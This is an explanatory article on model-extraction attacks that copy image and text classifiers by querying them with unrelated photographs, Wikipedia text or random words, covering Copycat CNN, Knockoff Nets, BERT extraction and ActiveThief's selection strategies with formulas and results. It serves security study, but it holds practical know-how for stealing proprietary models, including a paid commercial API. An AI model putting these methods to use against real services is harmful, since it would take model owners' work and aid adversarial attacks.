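# Model extraction with out-of-domain queries chosen by active learning

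## Model extraction and the data used to query a model

Model extraction, or model stealing, means copying a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without seeing its internals. The attacker trains a second model to reproduce the collected input-output pairs. Much of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) counted 97 papers with methods for copying a model's behaviour, 47 of them with methods for attacking image classifiers. In a newer version of the problem, an attacker distils a large language model by training another model on its answers, collected through many accounts at once. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes the earlier extraction attacks as the technical foundation for this kind of distillation.

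In one group of attacks, the attacker queries the target model with inputs unrelated to its task. The attacker selects which of these inputs to send using active learning, a form of training in which the learner chooses the examples to have labelled.

### The attacker's position

Suppose a company has trained a classifier to recognise 43 kinds of traffic sign and charges customers for each query. A customer uploads a picture and receives an answer, but the company keeps the architecture, weights and training photographs private. The company's model is called the victim model, and an attacker's copy of it is called the substitute model. The 43 kinds of sign match the classes in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of photographs that 13 of the 47 papers on image classifiers used to train the victim model.

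How much the answer contains depends on the service. Under label-only access, the customer gets only the top class, "stop sign". Other services return a probability for each of the 43 classes, and a few add an explanation, such as a map of the image regions that most affected the result. Richer answers usually produce better copies. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude from earlier comparisons that probabilities are more useful to an attacker than labels, and explanations more useful than probabilities.

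In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) divide attackers by motive into thieves and scouts. The thief wants to avoid the cost of building a model. Jagielski and colleagues cite a Google model of 340 million parameters whose training run required hardware worth 61,000 US dollars, and add that the search for a good design often costs more than the final training. With a copy, the thief can classify signs without paying or open a rival service. The scout wants the copy to prepare a further attack using adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small change that makes a classifier err. For instance, a faint pattern over a stop sign might cause it to be classified as a speed limit sign. Such patterns are much easier to compute with access to a model's weights, so the scout computes them on the copy and then tries them on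 the victim model.

Queries cost money, and providers cap them. An attacker's query budget is the number of inputs they can send. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, give the example of a service with 1,000 free queries a day, where an attack that needs 3,000 takes three days. Most experiments on image classifiers have used fewer than 50,000 queries, although attacks that generate artificial images often need millions.

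### Kinds of query data

The attacker also needs pictures to send to the victim model. The company needed correctly labelled photographs of signs, but the attacker can use unlabelled pictures because the victim supplies the labels. Even unlabelled pictures of the right kind may be hard to find. In *ACTIVETHIEF*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) call the attacker's collection the thief dataset and distinguish three sources for it.

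Problem-domain data resembles the victim's training data, such as other photographs of traffic signs in the example. Natural non-problem-domain data is real content in the right format but from another domain, such as web photographs of dogs and kitchens for an image classifier, or encyclopedia text for a classifier of film reviews. Synthetic non-problem-domain data is drawn from a standard probability distribution, for example by making every pixel an independent random number. Statisticians would call both kinds of non-problem-domain data out-of-distribution, meaning that they follow a different distribution from the victim's training data. Some problem-domain data may also be out-of-distribution, such as photographs of foreign signs under snow.

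*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats non-problem-domain attacks as a separate class from problem-domain attacks and from "data-free" attacks, which use no real data. However, it lists two well-known attacks, Knockoff Nets and ActiveThief, as both problem-domain and non-problem-domain. Oliynyk and colleagues also found the two classes hard to separate, because a large collection of web photographs will contain some street scenes, and so some traffic signs. Some researchers removed the overlapping categories, while others measured the overlap and left it in. In every paper that Oliynyk and colleagues classed as non-problem-domain, more than half of the samples were off-topic, which is a weaker condition than the name suggests.

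An attacker may lack suitable data, and Pal and colleagues give the example of medical images, which are difficult and expensive to obtain even in small numbers. Jagielski and colleagues observe, however, that someone who steals a classifier in order to use it already has the right kind of inputs, because they have data they want to label. Some data is also easy to collect. Anyone with a car and a camera can photograph road signs, and Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that problem-domain data is the most practical choice for attacking image classifiers. Out-of-domain queries make most sense where outsiders cannot get data from the domain, or where the attacker wants to use one ready-made collection against many victims. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) considers an extreme case, in which the attacker knows neither the purpose of the service nor the meaning of its output classes and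 sends pictures from ImageNet, a large public image collection.

### Why the answer to an irrelevant picture carries information

A person who looks for a traffic sign in a photograph of a tomato will say that there is none. The classifier in the example has no such option. Its last layer produces a score $z_i$ for each of its $K$ classes, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

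$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the picture shows. With only three classes (no entry, stop and speed limit) and scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the tomato, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A label-only service returns "no entry".

That answer is wrong or meaningless as a description of the tomato, but it accurately records how the victim behaves. The victim uses the same weights to process the tomato's red disc and the red disc on a no-entry sign, so a substitute that reproduces the victim's answers on thousands of varied photographs has to approximate some of the same internal computation.

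The idea is easiest to verify for a very simple victim. Logistic regression multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability $p$. An attacker who receives $p$ can undo the last step and is left with a linear equation:

$$w \cdot x + b = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For $d$ features there are $d+1$ unknowns, which $d+1$ independent inputs can determine even if those inputs are pure noise. Oliynyk and colleagues report that such equation-solving attacks take one to four queries per parameter and that the queries need not be meaningful. Deep networks generally can't be solved this way, so the attacker has to train a substitute, and the fit is limited by the coverage of the queries. Pal and colleagues show that querying with off-topic photographs can produce a usable copy of a deep classifier, but they do not test whether shared internal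 features are the reason. Researchers dispute how much the answers to off-topic queries reveal about the victim's behaviour on its own task.

Noise does badly against deep classifiers because the victim's labels carry little information when a few of them dominate. With 43 possible labels, each answer carries at most $\log_2 43 \approx 5.4$ bits, and only if all the labels are equally common. If the victim returned the same label for 90% of noise images and spread the rest evenly over the other 42, the average would fall to about 1 bit. Pal and colleagues found that, with uniform noise as input, their victims returned many of the labels only rarely, and the substitute never learned to recognise those classes. An earlier noise-based attack, discussed by Oliynyk and colleagues (2025), worked on classifiers of handwritten digits but failed on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Natural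 photographs vary more in colour and outline than noise does, so they tend to get a wider range of labels.

Out-of-domain queries do not guarantee a good copy. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports an attack on a classifier of colon-tissue images that used small everyday photographs and microscope images of kidney cells as queries. Probabilities usually help, but here the copy reached an accuracy of 37.06% when it learned from probabilities and 40.15% when it learned from labels alone. Blind guessing among the nine tissue types would give about 11%, so the copy learned something from the answers, but it was too inaccurate to be of practical use.

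### Agreement, accuracy and transferability

Let $f$ be the victim, $g$ the substitute, and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ a set of test pictures with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is the share of test pictures on which the two models give the same label. Accuracy is the share on which the substitute gives the correct one:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) = f(x_i)], \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) = y_i]$$

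The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The test pictures are traffic signs from the victim's test set. The attacker never has this set, so only the experimenter can compute these figures.

In a hypothetical test, the victim labels 90 of 100 signs correctly. Copy A repeats all ten of the victim's mistakes and makes five more. Copy B labels those ten signs correctly but mislabels eight others.

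| | Correct labels | Same label as the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 90 | 100 |
| Copy A | 85 | 95 |
| Copy B | 92 | 82 |

Copy B classifies signs more accurately than copy A but agrees with the victim less often. Someone planning a rival service would prefer copy B, while someone planning to fool the victim would prefer copy A. If the victim has accuracy $a$ and the copy has accuracy $b$, agreement can range from $a + b - 1$ to $1 - |a - b|$ (for accuracies that sum to at least 1). Two models with 90% accuracy may therefore agree on as few as 80% of the pictures.

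An extracted model rarely agrees fully with its victim. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all of the victim's training data and settings, and the best copy still agreed with the victim on only 93.4% of inputs. Agreement on every possible input is even harder to achieve. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some networks with a single hidden layer of $3k$ units require on the order of $p^k$ queries, where $p$ is the number of values that an input feature can take. For nine hidden units ($k = 3$) and 256 brightness levels per pixel, that is about 17 million queries. These networks are contrived worst cases, but the result explains why experimenters settle for agreement on a test set.

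A high score on the test set can also hide differences between copies. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, extracted a model that predicts from US census records whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. They then made thousands of near-copies of the substitute by randomly switching off a small share of its units. In the range where agreement with the victim was highest, between 20% and 74% of people received a conflicting prediction from at least one near-copy. This sounds worse than it is, because one conflicting prediction among 5,000 near-copies is enough for a person to be counted. By their other measure, which is fairer, the near-copy that deviated most from the reference model differed from it on 8% to 10% of people.

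Transferability is the share of adversarial examples built on the substitute that also fool the victim. It matters most to the scout, and it is the hardest of the three measures to compare across papers. Oliynyk and colleagues list 12 papers that report it, with maximum perturbations from 0.01 to 0.90, and larger perturbations fool almost any model more easily. Papers also define transferability differently. Pal and colleagues count every perturbed test image that the victim misclassifies, including those it would have misclassified unperturbed.

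### Active learning from a pool

With a million web photographs and a budget of 30,000 queries, the attacker has to choose. Zhao and colleagues write the ideal choice as

$$Q^{*} = \underset{Q \subset X,\ |Q| \le B}{\arg\max}\ I(Q; M)$$

where $X$ is the set of available inputs, $B$ the query budget, and $I(Q; M)$ the information that the answers to the queries $Q$ give about the victim $M$. The attacker cannot compute this quantity without already knowing the victim. Active learning replaces it with something the attacker can compute from the substitute.

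In pool-based active learning, the learner starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples, has a few of them labelled, and trains a first model on these. A selection strategy then ranks the remaining examples, for instance by how evenly the model's probabilities spread over the classes. The top-ranked batch goes to the labeller, the learner retrains the model, and the cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out. This differs from query synthesis, where the learner constructs new inputs instead of choosing them from a pool.

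In the usual active learning setting, the labeller is a human expert whose time is scarce. In model extraction, the labeller is the model being copied, and it labels every input, including out-of-domain ones. Because the goal is to agree with that model, its mistakes count as correct labels, whereas an expert's mistakes are errors in the training data.

A more important difference is the pool. In ordinary active learning, the pool and the future test examples come from the same distribution, so an example that teaches the model about the pool will probably teach it about the test examples too. An attacker who queries with web photographs has no such assurance, because the substitute will be used on traffic signs. Suppose the substitute's probabilities for a picture of a kitchen are split between "stop" and "no entry". The victim's answer will help the substitute learn the boundary between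 those classes among pictures of kitchens, but it may do little to help it learn the boundary among signs. A selection strategy can therefore rank the pool well by its own criterion and still do no better than random choice. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that researchers run the attack with and without the query optimisation and report both results.

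## Earlier attacks with unrelated images and text

*Copycat CNN* (Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the first attacks to copy deep image classifiers with unrelated photographs. The attackers had no selection strategy. They sent the victim all of their photographs, about 3.4 million, and kept only the top label for each.

### Copying with millions of photographs

Correia-Silva and colleagues got the idea from adversarial examples. These examples suggested to them that a network's classes extend well beyond the kind of picture in its training data, so they expected that a copy could learn the classes without seeing that kind of picture.

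Their attack has two steps. The attacker first queries the victim with public photographs, 3,297,259 from ImageNet and 123,403 from Microsoft COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The attacker ignores any labels that came with the photographs and stores each photograph with the victim's label. In the second step, the attacker takes a network already trained on another task, replaces its last layer with one that has an output for each of the victim's classes, and continues training it on the stored pairs, which is called fine-tuning.

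Correia-Silva and colleagues built three victim models and compared each copy with a rival model trained on a separate set of correctly labelled pictures from the victim's domain. The rival represents what a competitor might build without stealing. The accuracies are averages over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

| Victim's task | Classes | Victim | Copy from unrelated photographs | Rival with correct labels |
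|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 7 | 88.7% | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| Everyday objects | 9 | 95.3% | 94.0% | 82.1% |
| Pedestrian crossings in satellite images | 2 | 95.8% | 95.0% | 92.8% |

The copy beat the rival on all three tasks, though only by half a point on faces. In another test, Correia-Silva and colleagues kept the rival's pictures and replaced the correct labels with the victim's. Accuracy rose to 83.4% on faces, 90.0% on objects and 94.9% on crossings. They concluded that an attacker may gain more from the victim's predictions, mistakes included, than from a modest set of correct labels. Fine-tuning the first copy on these relabelled pictures raised accuracy on faces to 87.4% but barely improved the other two classifiers.

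These results overstate how well the attack works, for several reasons. The copies had the same architecture as their victims, and no victim had more than nine classes, which Correia-Silva and colleagues list as a limitation. The photographs were also closer to the object classifier's domain than the label "non-problem-domain" implies, because ImageNet contains many pictures of dogs, ships and trucks. The copy of the face classifier started from a network trained for face recognition, so it had learned a good deal about faces before the attacker sent any queries.

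Correia-Silva and colleagues also attacked Microsoft's Azure Emotion API, a commercial service that classified facial expressions. Its cheaper tier required the customer to mark where the face was. Most of the photographs contained no face, so the team marked each whole picture as a face, and the service returned an emotion for it. The queries cost 342 dollars and took almost four days. The service scored 35.1% on the test faces and the copy scored 34.1%, which the team describes as copying 97.3% of the service's performance. These scores are weak evidence for that claim, because two models with such low accuracy could give the same answer on almost any share of the faces, and the team did not report how often they did.

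The larger problem for an attacker is the number of queries. At 1,000 free queries a day, the Copycat attack would take more than nine years. Correia-Silva and colleagues tried discarding photographs to balance the classes, but preliminary results showed no benefit. They also discarded the photographs only after the victim model had labelled them, so this saved no queries.

### Learning which categories to query

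*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) added a fixed query budget to the problem. The attacker does not know the victim's architecture, its training data or what its output classes mean, but receives a probability for every class, which is more information than the Copycat attack used.

Orekondy and colleagues trained four victim models with the same 34-layer architecture. One sorted pictures into 256 general object categories (the Caltech-256 dataset), one recognised 200 species of bird (CUBS-200), one recognised 67 kinds of indoor scene, and one graded diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale from photographs of the retina. These are harder targets than those of Correia-Silva and colleagues. When Orekondy and colleagues tried an older attack designed for very simple models, the copies did no better than chance.

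The simplest version of Knockoff Nets draws pictures at random, without repeats, from a large pool such as ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The attacker then fine-tunes a network already trained on ImageNet until its probabilities match the victim's. Random selection covers the pool evenly, but it can waste queries, since an attacker would send the bird classifier many pictures of dogs.

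The adaptive version tries to learn from the answers which categories deserve more queries. It arranges the categories as a tree, with broad groups such as "animal" near the top and specific ones such as "sparrow" at the ends. To pick a query, the attacker starts at the top and moves down one branch at a time. Each branch $z$ has a running preference $H_t(z)$ at step $t$, and softmax turns the preferences at a fork into the probabilities $\pi_t(z)$ of choosing each branch. At the end of the path the attacker draws pictures from the category, queries the victim and computes a reward $r_t$. If the reward exceeds its recent average $\bar{r}_t$, the preferences along the chosen path rise and those of the alternatives fall:

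$$H_{t+1}(z_t) = H_t(z_t) + \alpha (r_t - \bar{r}_t)(1 - \pi_t(z_t))$$

$$H_{t+1}(z') = H_t(z') - \alpha (r_t - \bar{r}_t)\,\pi_t(z') \quad \text{for } z' \neq z_t$$

Here $z_t$ is the chosen branch, and the step size $\alpha$ is 1 divided by the number of times the attacker has chosen that branch. The published version has a plus sign in the second formula, which looks like a misprint because the standard algorithm that Orekondy and colleagues cite has a minus. Suppose a fork has two branches, "animal" and "vehicle", each with a preference of 0 and so a probability of 0.5. The attacker tries "animal" for the first time and gets a reward 0.4 above average. The preferences become 0.2 and −0.2, and the probability of choosing "animal" rises to about 0.60.

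Orekondy and colleagues tested three rewards, separately and in combination. Let $p_k$ be the victim's probability for class $k$, $\bar{p}_k$ its average over recent queries, and $q_k$ the copy's probability. Let $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ be the victim's two highest probabilities for the picture.

$$R^{\text{certainty}} = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$$

$$R^{\text{diversity}} = \sum_k \max(0,\ p_k - \bar{p}_k)$$

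$$R^{\text{loss}} = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

The certainty reward is high when the victim gives one class a much higher probability than the others. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 produce a reward of 0.84, while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 produce only 0.05. Orekondy and colleagues took a confident prediction as a sign that the picture resembles the victim's training data. On its own, this reward could lead the attacker to collect one easy class repeatedly. The diversity reward counters this by favoring classes that have been rare in the victim's recent predictions. The loss reward is high when the copy's prediction is far from the victim's. To combine the rewards, Orekondy and colleagues rescaled each to the range from 0 to 1, subtracted its recent average and added the results.

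The certainty reward favors pictures that the victim classifies confidently, while the usual advice in active learning is to query examples on which the learner, here the copy, is uncertain. The two criteria are compatible in principle because they concern different models. A picture that the victim classifies confidently and the copy gets wrong would score well on both certainty and loss. But an attacker who looks only at the copy's uncertainty cannot tell such a picture from one on which the victim is also uncertain.

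The policy also depends on a pool sorted into categories. It learns a preference for each category, so a good reward for one picture of a sparrow makes it more likely to choose other sparrow pictures. Without categories, each of the 1.2 million photographs would be a separate option that the attacker tries at most once, so a reward would give no guidance about the next choice. The categories do not have to match the victim's classes, and Orekondy and colleagues suggest that automatic clustering could replace human labels.

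In the original results, the copies made with ImageNet photographs came fairly close to two of the victims:

| Victim's task | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Copy as a share of victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech objects | 78.8% | 75.4% | 96% |
| Bird species | 76.5% | 68.0% | 89% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 47.7% | 82% |

The copy in the last row did worse than it appears, because guessing would score 20% on a test set with equal numbers of pictures in each of the five grades. The victim is 38.1 points above guessing and the copy 27.7, or 73% as much. The ranking also follows the share of the victim's classes that appear in ImageNet, which is 42% for the Caltech victim, 1% for the bird victim and zero for the retina victim. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* later reproduced the attack and examined how far it depends on such conditions.

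Orekondy and colleagues reported a modest gain from the adaptive policy. They found that it made better use of queries "in certain settings" and improved accuracy to some extent, but they present random selection as already sufficient for a good copy. Baltz and colleagues still used the adaptive policy in 2026, with the loss reward, although they drew their queries from the same dataset as the victim's training data.

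### Random words as queries

The same approach works on text, where the queries can be far stranger than unrelated photographs. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied victim models built on BERT, a language model that Google trained on a large body of text and released publicly. Developers adapt BERT to a task by adding a small output layer and fine-tuning it. The attackers did the same with the public BERT, using the victim's answers as training data. The paper appeared at about the same time as ActiveThief and cites an early version of it.

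The attackers used either random sequences of words from a Wikipedia vocabulary or real sentences and paragraphs from Wikipedia as queries. Neither was enough for tasks whose input has two related parts, so they added simple rules. To imitate a question about a passage, for instance, they picked random words from the passage, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark at the end. The result is nonsense, but it shares words with the passage, as a real question usually does.

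The four tasks were judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI), finding the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD), and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). The SQuAD score is F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The other scores are accuracies.

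| Task | Queries | Victim | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | 90.6 F1 | 79.1 F1 | 86.1 F1 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 76.1% | did not converge | 66.8% |

The BoolQ copy made with Wikipedia text hardly worked. It scored less than five points above the 62.1% that would come from always giving the more common answer. Fifty times as many queries raised the score to 72.7% at an estimated cost of 516 dollars, making this the most expensive attack in the study. On the SST-2 film reviews, a copy reached 89.6% with about 6,700 Wikipedia queries. Label-only access reduced scores only slightly, by 0.1 points on SST-2, 0.7 on MNLI and 0.8 on BoolQ.

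Krishna and colleagues also tested a victim that could decline to answer, which most classifiers cannot do. They trained it on a version of SQuAD in which a third of the questions have no answer in the passage. This victim marked 97.2% of the random-word queries and 78.6% of the Wikipedia queries as unanswerable. On real questions that do have an answer, the victim scored 82.1 F1, the copy trained on Wikipedia queries 67.6 and the copy trained on random-word queries 26.6. The random-word attack thus depended heavily on the victim having to answer. Krishna and colleagues note, however, that an attacker could drop most of the unanswerable queries before training the copy, though the attacker would still have had to send them.

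The copy's pretraining mattered even more than its queries. Krishna and colleagues repeated the SQuAD attack with a network that had no BERT-style training on general text. It reached 79.5 F1 when trained on the victim's answers to real SQuAD questions, but only 58.9 with Wikipedia queries and 55.9 with random words. Switching from SQuAD questions to Wikipedia queries lowered its score by about 21 points, compared with 4.5 for BERT. XLNet, a stronger language model, produced a better copy than BERT did from the same Wikipedia queries (89.2 against 86.1 F1), even though the victim was a BERT model.

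This result complicates the explanation of why irrelevant queries work. Much of the BERT copies' language ability came from the public model, and training on the victim's answers only had to adapt it to a task. Copycat CNN and Knockoff Nets also started with networks trained on large public image collections, so their accuracies do not show how much a copy could learn from the victim's answers alone.

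### Which nonsense queries helped most

The strangest queries were not the most useful. To find out what made a query useful, Krishna and colleagues trained five versions of the SQuAD victim with the same data and settings but different random starting weights. All five scored between 90 and 90.5 F1. The researchers then used F1 to measure how closely the five models' answers matched.

| Source of the questions | Average match between victims (F1) |
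|---|---|
| SQuAD training set | 96.9 |
| SQuAD development set | 90.4 |
| Wikipedia queries | 53.0 |
| Random-word queries | 41.2 |

The answer to a nonsense question therefore depends partly on chance variation in training. Krishna and colleagues took pools of nonsense queries ten times the size of the SQuAD training set and ranked the queries by how well the five victims agreed on them. They then trained copies on the highest-ranked queries, the lowest-ranked queries and random selections of the same size. The highest-ranked queries consistently produced the best copies. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was largest when the copy had few queries to learn from, which is when an attacker would most want to select queries well.

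Disagreement among several models is a common measure of uncertainty, and some active learning methods select the examples with the most of it. In this experiment that rule would have picked the worst queries, probably because the victims disagreed where their answers were arbitrary. Such answers carry information about one victim's quirks on nonsense, which have little to do with real questions. This explanation fits another of the study's findings, that the Wikipedia copy matched its victim at 86.6 F1 on real questions but at only 59.2 on new queries of the kind it was trained on. A gap between the pool and the test data would normally produce the opposite result, which suggests that the copy learned the regular part of the victim's behaviour and missed the arbitrary part.

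The experiment does not show that uncertainty is a bad guide in general. An attacker does not have five versions of the victim to compare, but can measure the substitute's uncertainty, which may be high because the victim's answer is arbitrary or because the substitute has not yet learned a regular pattern. Krishna and colleagues propose instead measuring agreement among several extracted copies and using it in an active learning method, but they left this for later work. They also chose each set of queries all at once, whereas an active learner would retrain and choose again after every batch. In early trials, they had limited success with query synthesis, using a method that swaps parts of a text to change a model's output.

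The queries with full agreement were still nonsense to people. Three graduate students answered twenty of them from each pool. Their answers matched the victims' on 23% of the Wikipedia queries and 22% of the random-word queries. They answered 77% of real SQuAD questions correctly. The students said they had mostly looked for words shared by the question and the passage. The victims may have used a similar shortcut for some queries, but it does not explain most of their answers.

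### A poor copy from mismatched images

In the colon-tissue experiment in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a recent survey, extraction with queries far from the victim's task failed. The victim's accuracy was 85.72%, down from 93.64% because the researchers had deliberately corrupted part of its training data in an earlier stage of the experiment. The survey's text puts the copies' accuracy at about 37% and 40%, but its table gives 34.69% with full probabilities and 36.32% with labels only. The survey does not explain the difference, but the table's figures are more likely to be right because 36.32% appears again as the starting accuracy in the next experiment.

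In both sets of figures, the copies reached less than half of the victim's accuracy, while the weakest of the three Knockoff Nets copies above reached 82% of its victim's. Copies trained on labels scored slightly higher than copies trained on probabilities, by 1.6 or 3.1 points. This difference could be chance, since there is only one result for each setting. Alternatively, the victim's exact probabilities for a picture of a household object or a kidney cell may be as arbitrary as a BERT model's answers to random words, in which case copying them precisely would not help.

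Probabilities did help elsewhere in the same survey, when the victim classified the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. With Knockoff Nets queries, the copy reached 87.32% when it received probabilities and 83.51% when it received labels. Public photograph collections contain many animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10, but few images of stained colon tissue. However, the tissue experiment did not include a copy trained on tissue images, so it cannot separate the effect of the mismatched queries from other causes, such as the difficulty of the task.

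## How ActiveThief chooses its queries

The adaptive version of Knockoff Nets learned which categories of photograph deserved more queries, so it needed a pool already sorted into categories. ActiveThief, the attack Pal and colleagues published in 2020, works on an unsorted pool. The attacker runs every photograph through the current substitute and uses the outputs to choose which ones to send to the victim. This uses no queries, because the attacker owns the substitute. It also suits label-only access, where the victim returns only its top class, because the attacker can still read the substitute's full probabilities.

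### The loop

In the image experiments, the thief dataset held 100,000 training photographs from a reduced-resolution copy of ImageNet, without their category labels, and another 20,000 for validation. For text classifiers, Pal and colleagues used about 89,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker picks a random set of inputs from the pool, the seed set.
2. The attacker sends the new inputs to the victim and stores each one with the victim's label.
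3. The attacker trains a substitute from scratch on all the pairs collected so far.
4. The attacker runs the substitute on every remaining input in the pool and records its probabilities.
5. A selection strategy picks the next batch, and the attacker returns to step 2.

After the last batch, the attacker trains the substitute once more and keeps it, so ten rounds of selection take eleven training runs. Every run begins with the same random weights, according to an earlier version of the paper, *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019). Unlike the copies in Copycat CNN and Knockoff Nets, an ActiveThief substitute has no pretraining, so its agreement with the victim is better evidence of how much can be learned from the victim's labels. The attacker did have one advantage in the main experiments, because the substitute had the same architecture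 as the victim.

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, give two reasons for choosing examples in batches rather than retraining after every label. One extra example has almost no measurable effect on a deep network, and a full training run for each label would take far too long. The drawback for an attacker is having to choose hundreds of queries at a time, before seeing the answer to any of them.

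### Where the budget goes

Pal and colleagues set aside 20% of the query budget for validation and 10% for the seed set, and divided the rest equally among the rounds. If $B$ is the budget, $\eta$ the validation share, $k_0$ the size of the seed set and $N$ the number of rounds, each batch contains

$$k = \frac{(1-\eta)B - k_0}{N}$$

inputs. For ten rounds, this gives:

| Use of the queries | Share | Budget of 10,000 | Budget of 30,000 |
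|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, chosen at random | 20% | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Seed set, chosen at random | 10% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Chosen by the selection strategy | 70% | 7,000 (700 per round) | 21,000 (2,100 per round) |

After each pass through the training data, the attacker compares the substitute's labels with the victim's on the validation inputs, which are never used to train the substitute. At the end, the attacker keeps the version with the highest F1 score. For each class, F1 combines the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are right with the share of the class's inputs that it identifies. Because the validation inputs are also web photographs, this step selects the version that best matches the victim on web photographs, which may not be the one that best matches it on traffic signs.

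The split also limits how much a selection strategy can achieve. Whatever strategy the attacker uses, 30% of the queries are random.

### Random choice and uncertainty

The random strategy is the baseline. Its choices do not depend on the substitute, so Pal and colleagues skipped the rounds for this strategy and trained once on the whole selection.

The uncertainty strategy ranks inputs by how evenly the substitute's probabilities spread over the classes. If $q_k(x)$ is the substitute's probability for class $k$ on input $x$, the entropy is

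$$H(x) = -\sum_k q_k(x) \ln q_k(x)$$

The attacker queries the $k$ inputs with the highest entropy. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum when all classes are equally likely. The maximum is 1.10 for three classes and 3.76 for the 43 traffic-sign classes.

Suppose the substitute has three classes (no entry, stop and speed limit) and the pool contains three candidates. Candidate A has probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, so the substitute hardly distinguishes between the classes. B has 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, split almost evenly between no entry and stop. C has 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, so the substitute confidently classifies it as no entry. Their entropies are about 1.10, 0.74 and 0.11, so the uncertainty strategy picks A.

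If the substitute's probabilities were an accurate forecast of the victim's label, entropy would equal the average information that label carries, which is 1.58 bits for A and 0.16 bits for C. The strategy is therefore sensible when the forecast is good. Early in an attack the forecast is poor because the substitute has learned from few labels.

### K-center

The K-center strategy spreads the queries out. It treats each input that the victim has already labelled as a center and picks the candidate farthest from its nearest center. The K in the name is the number of centers to choose, not the number of classes. With $q(x)$ for the substitute's whole list of probabilities, $U$ for the remaining pool and $L$ for the labelled inputs, the next pick is

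$$x^{*} = \underset{x \in U}{\arg\max}\ \min_{c \in L}\ \lVert q(x) - q(c) \rVert_2^2$$

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, here squared. The chosen input then becomes a center, and the attacker repeats the calculation until the batch is full. The attacker needs no answers from the victim while filling the batch, because the centers' positions also come from the substitute's predictions.

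Suppose there is one existing center in the example, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. For candidate A the squared distance is $0.06^2 + 0.03^2 + 0.03^2$, or about 0.005. The full comparison is:

| Candidate | Probabilities | Entropy | Squared distance to the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.130 |
| C | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.505 |

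K-center picks C, which the uncertainty strategy ranks last, and C becomes a center. B is 0.461 from C and 0.130 from the old center, so its distance to the nearest center is still 0.130. A's is still 0.005, so K-center picks B next if the batch has room for a second input.

Sener and Savarese, who introduced this strategy for deep networks, derived it from a bound on the substitute's error. The bound uses balls of equal radius, one centered on each labelled example, with the radius just large enough for the balls to cover the whole pool. Under certain assumptions, including zero error on the labelled examples, the average error over the pool is at most a term that grows with the radius plus a term that shrinks as the pool grows. A new label therefore improves the bound only if it allows a smaller radius. Finding the best set of centers exactly is too hard for large pools, but the farthest-point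 rule always gives a radius at most twice the smallest possible.

This argument gives an attacker less assurance than it gives an ordinary learner, because the bound applies only to the pool. A selection could cover the web photographs in the pool perfectly and still leave the traffic signs uncovered.

The second reason is that ActiveThief measures distance between the predicted probabilities, whereas Sener and Savarese used the activations of the network's last fully connected layer. Softmax removes most of the difference between two confident predictions of the same label. For example, scores of (10, 0, 0) and (20, 0, 0) are far apart, but both become almost exactly (1, 0, 0). Images of a tomato and a red car that the substitute confidently labels "no entry" therefore occupy nearly the same point. Once the attacker has queried one, K-center is unlikely to pick the other.

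The problem is greatest with two classes, as in the film-review tasks. The two probabilities add up to 1, so every review lies on one line. The seed set alone puts a thousand or more centers on that line. A confident substitute places most reviews near the ends, so the largest gaps are in the middle. K-center would then probably choose many of the same reviews as the uncertainty strategy.

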